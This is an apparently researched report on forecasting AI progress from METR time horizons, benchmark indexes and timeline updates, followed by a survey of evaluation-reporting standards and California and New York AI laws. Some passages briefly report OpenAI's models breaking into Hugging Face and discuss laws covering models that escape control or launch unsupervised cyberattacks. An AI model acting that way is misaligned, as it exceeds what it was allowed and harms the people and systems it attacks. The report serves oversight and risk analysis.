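METR's confidence interval for Mythos Preview's horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the true horizon was 16 hours, the doubling time was 4.8 months. If it was 55 hours, the doubling time was 0.9 months. If it was 8.5 hours, Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6.

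Some forecasters would be tempted to put 16 into a spreadsheet and carry on. This treats the lowest value that fits METR's wording as the measurement, and it biases the trend towards slow growth. The correct method asks how likely each possible trend was to produce the published statement. For an exact measurement $x$, that likelihood is proportional to

$$\varphi\left(\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

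whereas for a statement that the estimate was above a bound $b$, it is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{b - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the horizon the trend predicts and $\sigma$ is the measurement error, both on a scale where each doubling is one unit. As before, $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve and $\Phi$ is the probability of a value below a given point. METR's interval for Mythos Preview is 2.7 doublings wide, which implies a $\sigma$ of about 0.7 doublings.

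The table compares three doubling times that a forecaster considered equally likely beforehand.

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon after two months | Probability if the result is entered as exactly 16 hours | Probability if it is entered as above 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 48 hours | 4% | 42% |
| 2 months | 24 hours | 40% | 34% |
| 4 months | 17 hours | 56% | 23% |

Entering METR's result as a point nearly rules out the fastest trend, while entering it as a bound makes that trend the most likely of the three, though not by much. The example treats Opus 4.6's 12 hours as exact. Accounting for the uncertainty in that figure would bring the percentages in the last column closer together.

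A forecaster who has the whole interval can do better than either method. On a log scale, the midpoint of METR's interval for Mythos Preview is about 22 hours. But the midpoint for Opus 4.6 is 19 hours, well above METR's published estimate, so this method probably overestimates. A verdict such as "below the threshold" is an upper bound, so its likelihood is $\Phi$ instead of the $1 - \Phi$ used for a lower bound.

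### Inferring a time horizon from an index score

Before METR published a horizon for Mythos Preview, an outside forecaster tried to infer it from Anthropic's version of the index. The forecaster read the scores off a graph as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and about 161 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also estimated that the index was growing at 1.86 times its old pace if the faster trend began at Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times if it began at Opus 4.6.

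The forecaster used the higher figure. Two months at 4.28 times the normal pace is about 8.6 months of progress. With the horizon normally doubling every three months, that makes 2.86 doublings, which would take Opus 4.6's 12 hours to

$$12 \times 2^{2.86} \approx 87 \text{ hours}$$

METR's later interval ended at 55 hours, so this estimate was probably too high. Simpler conversions from the same graph give estimates inside the interval. Anthropic used to take about six months to gain 8 points, which is enough time for two doublings and gives roughly 50 hours. When Epoch AI launched its index, its rule of thumb was that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling, which gives 36 hours. But METR's interval is so wide that falling inside it is only weak evidence that these conversions are accurate.

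The 87-hour estimate went wrong because it relied on a growth rate fitted to one jump between two models. The rate behind the figure of 4.28, 67 points a year, should have added 11 points in two months, but the graph showed 8. The forecaster noticed the mismatch and stressed that the numbers were very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, looked only for accelerations with a single starting point and called for better methods for gradual ones.

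*We need Git for AI Timelines* made an even rougher guess about the 80% horizon. It started from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes and assumed about 240 minutes for Mythos Preview, which implied a doubling time of 34 to 40 days. Assuming 180 minutes instead gave 45 days. These figures show how fast progress would have been if the guesses were right, but they are not new evidence about the model.

### How forecasters did in 2025

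Forecasts of benchmark scores can be fairly accurate despite these problems. AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers and expecting rapid progress, to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Roughly a third also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start, including o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
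|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The forecasters did much worse on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They expected $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges included that figure.

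Several benchmark outcomes were hard to determine. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and nobody had tested newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A score of 1 on a task means matching the human experts, and 0 means no improvement on the code supplied. Gemini's average would have been 1.09, almost exactly the median forecast, if it had matched the experts on the two missing tasks, but only 0.81, making the forecast much too high, if it had made no progress on them.

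OSWorld's outcome rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch had written its review. The benchmark's owners also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasters were partly predicting scores on a version of the test that didn't exist yet. For FrontierMath, the starting score came from OpenAI and the final one from Epoch, whose best result for o3 was 18.7%. Starting from Epoch's figure, the year's gain was 22 points instead of about 17. OpenAI's o3 score also strongly influenced the forecasts. The median forecast was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced the score and about 10% too high afterward.

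Forecasters may have judged the models correctly but overestimated their scores on SWE-bench Verified because some of its questions were faulty. Epoch doubted that faulty questions had capped the scores, since earlier analyses suggested that only 5% to 10% were flawed. But OpenAI's later audit found enough flawed tasks that a model failing all of them could score at most about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%.

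Many participants forecast Cybench scores that were too low, partly because they thought developers would avoid reporting high scores, which might bring unwelcome scrutiny. Some made the same mistake about OpenAI's ratings of its own models' risks. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, but the company dropped that category in April 2025, so the question could not be scored. Forecasters should allow for withheld results without assuming that every developer will withhold every awkward one.

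### The AI Futures Project from April to August 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026 and explained its inputs each time, so it is a good example of forecasting from partial evidence. The main milestone in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published on April 2, was an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

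Kokotajlo and Lifland called METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting automated coding. They had switched to METR's newer task suite and added three recent models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive.

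*We need Git for AI Timelines* objected that the last change was large and barely explained, and attributed about half of Kokotajlo's 18-month shift to it. Dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings, which would take six months at the new doubling time or nearly nine at the old one, so the post's estimate is at the high end. The post also complained that quarterly updates were too slow, since Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five days after this update. A member of the team replied that smaller, more frequent updates were possible but would take more effort.

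By August the group was less satisfied with time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how much the trend will steepen. The group added two other inputs, developers' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and gave uplift the most weight.

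The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the speed-up beyond 1, written $u - 1$, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. The method has a clearer finishing line than time horizons, but its starting data are worse. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's surveys suggested a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, or a doubling of $u - 1$ about every two months.

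The group argued that staff probably exaggerate, but that consistent exaggeration wouldn't change the doubling time much. That is reasonable if the surveys are comparable, but these weren't, because the 1.25 was the median for about 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users and the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May. Kokotajlo's figure of five months was much more cautious than the surveys implied.

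All three inputs gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But it chose many of the parameters by judgement and admitted that its existing views might have subconsciously influenced those choices. Its members still disagreed widely about when an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070.

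### The move to 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is harder than the automated coder. It requires an AI so good at research that a company would prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change.

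The group needed to know how much of Anthropic's faster pace was due to AI, because AI's contribution can feed back into further progress. If progress is $r$ times as fast as before, and AI caused a fraction $f$ of the increase, the AI-driven pace is

$$1 + f(r - 1)$$

METR's index estimate for the overall pace is 1.9 and its guess for AI's share is 80%, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. But the answer could be very different, because METR's plausible range for the overall pace is 1.3 to 3 and it is also uncertain about AI's share.

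| Share of the increase due to AI | Overall pace 1.3 | Overall pace 1.9 | Overall pace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.72 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

A speed-up at the low end of METR's range would not be very surprising, since Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. The case for a large revision therefore depends on the true figure being near METR's central estimate or higher.

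Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date.

| Method | Predicted date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in workers' self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
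| Extend the growth in speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's full model with an AI-driven pace of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

Most of these inputs appear to come from Anthropic, and some from the same METR assessment, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with independent data. The full model also gave a later date when the group required it to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors but doubted that they would change the main conclusions.

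### Should a redacted judgement change a forecast this much?

Cotra thinks so, and called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, although Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for attributing the faster pace to AI. One argument for this view is that METR's team saw far more than anyone else outside Anthropic. The team also had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so its expectations are less likely to have biased the assessment toward that finding.

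Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that even someone who doubts AI's role should revise their forecast. If progress has sped up and AI contributed little, progress was probably easier than people thought, unless hiring or the computing used for experiments also grew much faster. Either explanation points to earlier dates. This part of the argument relies mainly on the index, which readers can partly check, rather than on the redacted 80%.

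But Davidson reaches that conclusion by taking the assessment "at face value", and is more cautious about what happens next. A shortage of computing for experiments could still limit how far AI speeds up its own development. METR found no clear bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, and Davidson treated the finding as only slight evidence against such a limit. Davidson therefore updated strongly towards early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards runaway acceleration after that.

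The sceptical case starts from how surprising the claim was. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave a probability below 4% to an AI-driven pace of 1.7 or more in November. Taking 4% as the starting point, the new probability $P$ follows from

$$\frac{P}{1 - P} = L \times \frac{0.04}{0.96}$$

where $L$ is how many times likelier METR was to report what it did if the pace really was that high than if it wasn't. With $L$ at 6, the probability rises to 20%. It takes an $L$ of 24 to reach 50%. The February 2027 date comes from a model run that treats the 1.7 as known, which would require far stronger evidence. Lifland and colleagues could reply that the 4% came from a model they now think was wrong, and that a more sensible starting point would have been higher. That is probably true, but readers can't see enough of METR's evidence to estimate $L$.

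dprkay replotted METR's graph of Anthropic's index and found that a one-time jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted quite well. If AI caused 80% of that increase in slope, the AI-driven pace would be 1.5 instead of 1.7. dprkay didn't accuse METR of anything, but worried that it had framed the result strongly when the data could speak for itself. dprkay also acknowledged that METR could share hardly any of the relevant data.

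Mowshowitz made only minor changes, for a different reason. People inside the leading companies had long warned of short timelines, and Mowshowitz had already taken that into account. Much of METR's redacted evidence probably came from the same companies, so forecasters who had trusted those insiders learned less from it and risked counting the same information twice. It was more informative for anyone who had dismissed the insiders, because METR's team had inspected the data itself.

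A moderate revision to the forecast seems best supported. The index is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, so a forecaster can move dates earlier on that basis alone. The forecast should treat AI's share of the increase as a wide range, from about half to nearly all, instead of a fixed 80%. If Anthropic keeps publishing scores for its internal models, the next year of index scores will at least help show whether the faster pace continues. The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, up from roughly 15, so the two trends should differ by about 7 points after six months.

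## What do reporting standards and laws ask for?

Forecasters would have to guess much less if every published score came with its test conditions and every developer listed the tests it had run. Since 2025, researchers, the Canadian government and OpenAI have written voluntary standards for reporting AI test results, and California and New York have passed binding laws. The standards cover test conditions fairly well, while the laws require only summaries and deal only with catastrophic risk. None of these standards or laws requires a developer to list every benchmark it ran.

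### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is one of the most detailed standards, but it covers only benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its authors include staff of METR, SecureBio and the research organisation GovAI. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

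| Part of the report | What STREAM asks the developer to state |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The danger the test relates to, the results that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how the graders worked, and how far they agreed |
| Elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts and tools |
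| Performance | Average or best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people scored on the same test, or why no human comparison makes sense |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements |

The developer's own predictions would be especially useful to forecasters, because the developer has seen results that nobody else has.

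STREAM also has a procedure for details that would be dangerous to publish. The developer leaves them out of the public report, shows them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. Anyone scoring the report can then give credit for the missing item. Readers still can't see the details, but they don't have to rely only on the developer's word.

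McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could get full marks for clearly describing a badly designed test. STREAM also applies only to tests that the developer has chosen to report. It could discourage some reporting, because documenting 28 criteria takes work and, in the economic models of disclosure, companies withhold more results when publishing costs more. The three-page template that comes with STREAM should reduce that work.

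### Three system cards compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) scored the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025. Some other companies had published no report for their main model, or too little to compare. All three reports predate STREAM, so the scores show what the developers disclosed without STREAM to follow.

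All three scorers helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved some judgement. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately before the group resolved any differences. They also sent each company its results for comment.

Disclosure varied from test to test. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one test of laboratory knowledge, but 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. Together, the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. A developer could therefore improve its reports a good deal by adopting its rivals' best practices.

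Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores without labelled confidence intervals. Google gave labelled intervals but compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with people. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

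The version of the virology test that OpenAI used also failed to show an improvement in its models. It had one correct choice per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where the model must pick every correct choice. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A forecaster relying on OpenAI's report would have recorded no progress between the two models. OpenAI had stated the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so OpenAI wasn't concealing the improvement. But it could have warned readers that the easier version might no longer show progress between models.

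None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or specific results that would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic, for example, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing one. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan, which pose very different levels of danger. One redacted example would have helped. The failure to state what results would have overturned the conclusions is a bigger problem, because readers can't properly weigh a conclusion without knowing that.

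### Audit Cards

Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in April 2025, focus on the circumstances of an evaluation. Their six headings cover who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues also want evaluators to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout the card.

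One useful item to report is when a result stops being valid, for instance after substantial further training. This would help readers judge whether findings from an early snapshot of a model still apply to the version on sale.

When Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing reports, 12 gave some account of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Scores varied even within one company, with the average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 on the scale from 0 to 2. As with STREAM, a high score doesn't mean that the evaluation was good. A report can get full marks for review by saying that nobody reviewed the work and explaining why.

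Audit Cards refer evaluators to other standards for technical details, so a card alone wouldn't let anyone reproduce a score. It is mainly useful for exposing conflicts of interest and limited access.

### Evaluation Cards

Because developers may not bother to fill in another form, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built software that collects results from existing sources and shows readers which details are missing. It also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, GPT-5's 99.4% on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a benchmark in a collection by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

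By June 2026 the software covered about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. About 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt or temperature. Where a developer and an outside party had reported the same result, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of these details and the developers 0.0%. These figures could make reporting look worse than it is, because the database depends partly on community contributions and may lack details that were published elsewhere.

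Independent confirmation was also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. These gaps look much worse than those in Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA Diamond, but the database covers many kinds of test and setup rather than one simple exam. Different setups probably explain many of the gaps, though nobody can confirm this when the settings are missing.

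Evaluation Cards go further than the other standards on unreported runs, but mostly in their framework rather than their software. The framework, based on a review of 52 papers, includes evaluators' plans for a test and any pilot runs. The software omits these because it includes only what is likely to appear in published documents. Reuel and colleagues expect evaluators to record them in separate preregistration systems, where people state in advance what they will test. Without such a record, a developer can run a benchmark, dislike the score and publish nothing, and the database will not show that the run took place.

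### The Canadian and OpenAI guidance

ISED's guide asks evaluators to disclose at least five things: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest. If another model grades the answers, for example, evaluators should give that model's version and instructions. They should also say when they wrote the questions, since the right answer to "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" can change. Almost every result should have a confidence interval.

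The guide recommends different disclosures for the public, trusted bodies and the developer. It also recommends keeping a large share of the test questions secret, which protects the benchmark but makes reruns harder. Evaluators could still list by number the questions a model got right, but the guide doesn't ask for this.

The most useful part of OpenAI's May 2026 guidance is its advice that evaluators choose a harness based on the claim they want to make.

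| Claim | Suitable harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use | The tools, budget and harness, and why they fit the claim |
| One system outperforms another | A shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared setup, costs and known limitations |
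| Safeguards can withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by the type of attacker in question | The safeguards tested, the attack method and the budget |

This distinction settles much of the argument over ARC-AGI-3, because GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the two harnesses support different claims.

OpenAI also recommends calling a score a lower bound if it was still rising at the largest budget. Where evaluators can count repeated attempts, it suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, that is

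$$\text{expected cost per success} = \frac{c}{p}$$

If a model succeeds at a hacking task 5% of the time and each attempt costs $20, a success costs about $400 on average. Many criminals could afford that, even though a 5% score looks harmless.

The guidance ends with a list of details that future standards should require, including the tested system, the budget, and checks for cheating and memorised answers. The list omits confidence intervals, who paid for the work, and unpublished tests. Every item on it is subject to a wide exception for "any security or confidentiality concerns".

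OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to test its models with at least a baseline run in Codex, its coding agent, and suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. Using Codex should keep evaluators from underestimating OpenAI's models, but could put other companies' models at a disadvantage. The guidance is for outside evaluators, and OpenAI didn't follow it when it left the harness out of the opening of its own launch post for GPT-6 Astra.

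### Cotra's case for evidence transparency

Checklists help readers interpret a result, but they don't necessarily show the evidence behind an evaluator's judgement. In September 2026, Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of that evidence as possible, a principle Cotra calls evidence transparency. Cotra wrote that companies' safety claims are usually too vague for anyone to verify, so the first need is more and better evidence about the risks and how companies manage them.

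Cotra expects three benefits:

- **Companies would learn from each other.** Social and legal obstacles make it hard to share details privately with a competitor, so researchers mostly learn about rivals' work from public documents, which often lack the practical details.
- **Outside scientists could contribute to safety standards.** They would share the harm from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster development, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
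- **Readers could judge the evaluators.** A company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator if everyone could see how thin the evidence was.

Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could form their own view on difficult scientific questions. Cotra accepts that evaluators will never achieve this completely, because they have limited time and companies need to protect their intellectual property. METR's report on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, explained its methods but didn't include the prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the incident about as well as Cotra could.

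The first benefit conflicts most with companies' interests. Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment because the details might help other developers move faster. The assessment appeared six weeks after Cotra's essay and fell well short of the ideal. Cotra wants companies to copy each other's safety methods, but evidence about the speed of AI research can also reveal how to train better models. The conflict should be milder for ordinary benchmark results, since a list of the tasks a model passed reveals little about how the company trained it.

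### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds. Its final version, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, copies much of California's text.

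| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part | The same, but the framework must describe the company's approach "in detail" |
| What goes only to officials | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models, normally every three months, and reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days | The same summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours |
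| Who receives it | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue for penalties | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold. It is trivial for the largest developers, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit probably deters them more than the fine does.

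Forecasters will get little information directly from these laws. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. The laws don't cover a coding or mathematics score unless the company used it to assess catastrophic risk. Even then, the company has to publish only a summary of the results, so a verdict such as "below our threshold" might be enough. California encourages developers to match the best practices in their industry but doesn't require them to.

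The rules also require little public reporting on unreleased models. A company must publish its report when it makes a model available to others, but giving a model to an outside evaluator for testing doesn't count as making it available. If only the company's staff use a model, the company sends its risk assessment to officials in confidence. Many of the models that mattered most in METR's November assessment of Anthropic were unreleased.

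### Outside evaluators and redactions under the state laws

Neither law requires a company to hire an outside evaluator. The company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators and say how far they were involved in assessing each new model, but it may report that they were not involved at all. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The Legislature dropped this requirement from the final law.

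Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without strong outside verification, the state may only be able to act on fairly egregious violations. This is a serious weakness, because an official who reads a summary usually can't tell what the company left out. SB 53 does protect some insiders who could tell, by barring developers from stopping or punishing safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General.

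The redaction rules are better. A company may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the redacted one.

But these rules apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. METR wrote and published its own November assessment, so Anthropic apparently had no duty under SB 53 to justify each redaction in it. What readers learn about redactions in an evaluator's reports still depends on the terms of the evaluator's contract.

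Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could deter a company from using a reassuring summary to hide an alarming result. It doesn't affect a launch table that leaves out a disappointing coding score, because such a table isn't a statement about catastrophic risk.

A company can also face a penalty for breaking its own published framework. If a developer voluntarily promised in its framework to let outside evaluators publish without its approval, the state could enforce that promise. This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also change a framework, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

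### Enforcement, amendments and federal override

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York began registering large AI developers under its RAISE Act on November 10, 2026. The office that keeps the register can itself act, after a hearing, against a developer that fails to file or gives false information. A week after registration opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

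The RAISE Act reached its final form in March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law. The new state office can also write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This may be the easiest route to more detailed reporting, since officials might be able to specify what a summary must contain without a new law. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, supports this general approach because the technology changes too fast for more prescriptive rules.

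California's law may also change. In August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues point out in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California still has to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be. They also think the state needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

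Congress could override much of this state regulation. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. As of December 2026, nobody had formally introduced it, so the state laws stand.

### European rules and securities law

The European Union's AI Act requires disclosures to regulators, whereas California requires them on the company's website, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and keep technical documentation, including the evaluation results, for the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties.

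The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, asks developers to send the office a report on each of these models. Developers publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce serious risks. European officials may therefore be able to check claims that forecasters can't, but forecasters won't necessarily learn what the officials find.

US securities law forbids developers that sell shares to the American public, as Anthropic now does, from misleading investors about facts that matter to them. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main anti-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. A company might be liable if it claimed to lead the industry in coding while hiding several important tests on which competitors did better, but it probably wouldn't be if it never mentioned those tests, unless another rule required it to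 disclose them. Investors can sue under the anti-fraud rule themselves, whereas only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties under the California and New York AI laws.

### What each standard or law would tell a forecaster

The table compares what companies or evaluators are supposed to make public under each standard or law. It leaves out European law, under which most test results go to regulators, and securities law, which has no list of required test details.

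The standards cover the model version and the harness best. No standard or law requires results for each task, although the database behind Evaluation Cards accepts them. The lack of a complete list of tests is probably the most damaging gap, because a developer could document ten good results perfectly and leave out 30 bad ones. A state could narrow this gap without much burden by requiring developers to name every benchmark they ran on a released model, even without the scores.

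| What a forecaster needs | STREAM | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards | ISED | OpenAI's guidance | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | Only the scope of the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only the release date |
| Full task set | Number of questions and one example | No | Name of the benchmark and subset | A description | A description | No |
| Harness | Yes | In general terms | Prompt and model settings | Yes, as part of the settings | Yes | No |
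| Trials | Yes | No | Only the scoring rule | No, but asks for confidence intervals | Yes | No |
| Results for each task | No | No | Optional | No | No | No |
| List of tests run | No | No | Only through separate preregistration | No | No | Only assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Redactions stated | Yes, with a statement from an independent body | No | Shows missing details, but not why they are missing | A general description of withheld material | No | Yes, with reasons where possible |

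## How can a score be checked without releasing the test or company secrets?

A benchmark score can mislead if the developer trained on the questions, dropped the tests that went badly, or tested a different model from the one it released. No single check catches all of these problems. The easiest checks require a lot of trust in the developer. For stronger checks, outsiders must run the test themselves or see confidential evidence.

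### Publishing results task by task

Every benchmark run produces a record of which tasks the model passed, but most testers publish only the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should release the full record by default and presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

These records make it easier to compare two models. Suppose an old model solves 400 of 500 tasks (80%) and a new one solves 415 (83%). The two averages fit very different records:

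| What the reader knows | Both solve | Only the old model | Only the new model | Neither | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the averages | ? | ? | ? | ? | 3 points (−1.8 to 7.8) |
| Task results, similar models | 390 | 10 | 25 | 75 | 3 points (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Task results, dissimilar models | 340 | 60 | 75 | 25 | 3 points (−1.5 to 7.5) |

With *n* tasks, of which only the old model solves *b* and only the new one solves *c*, the standard error of the gain is

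$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

The error is smaller when the models' results differ on fewer tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison whenever practical, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

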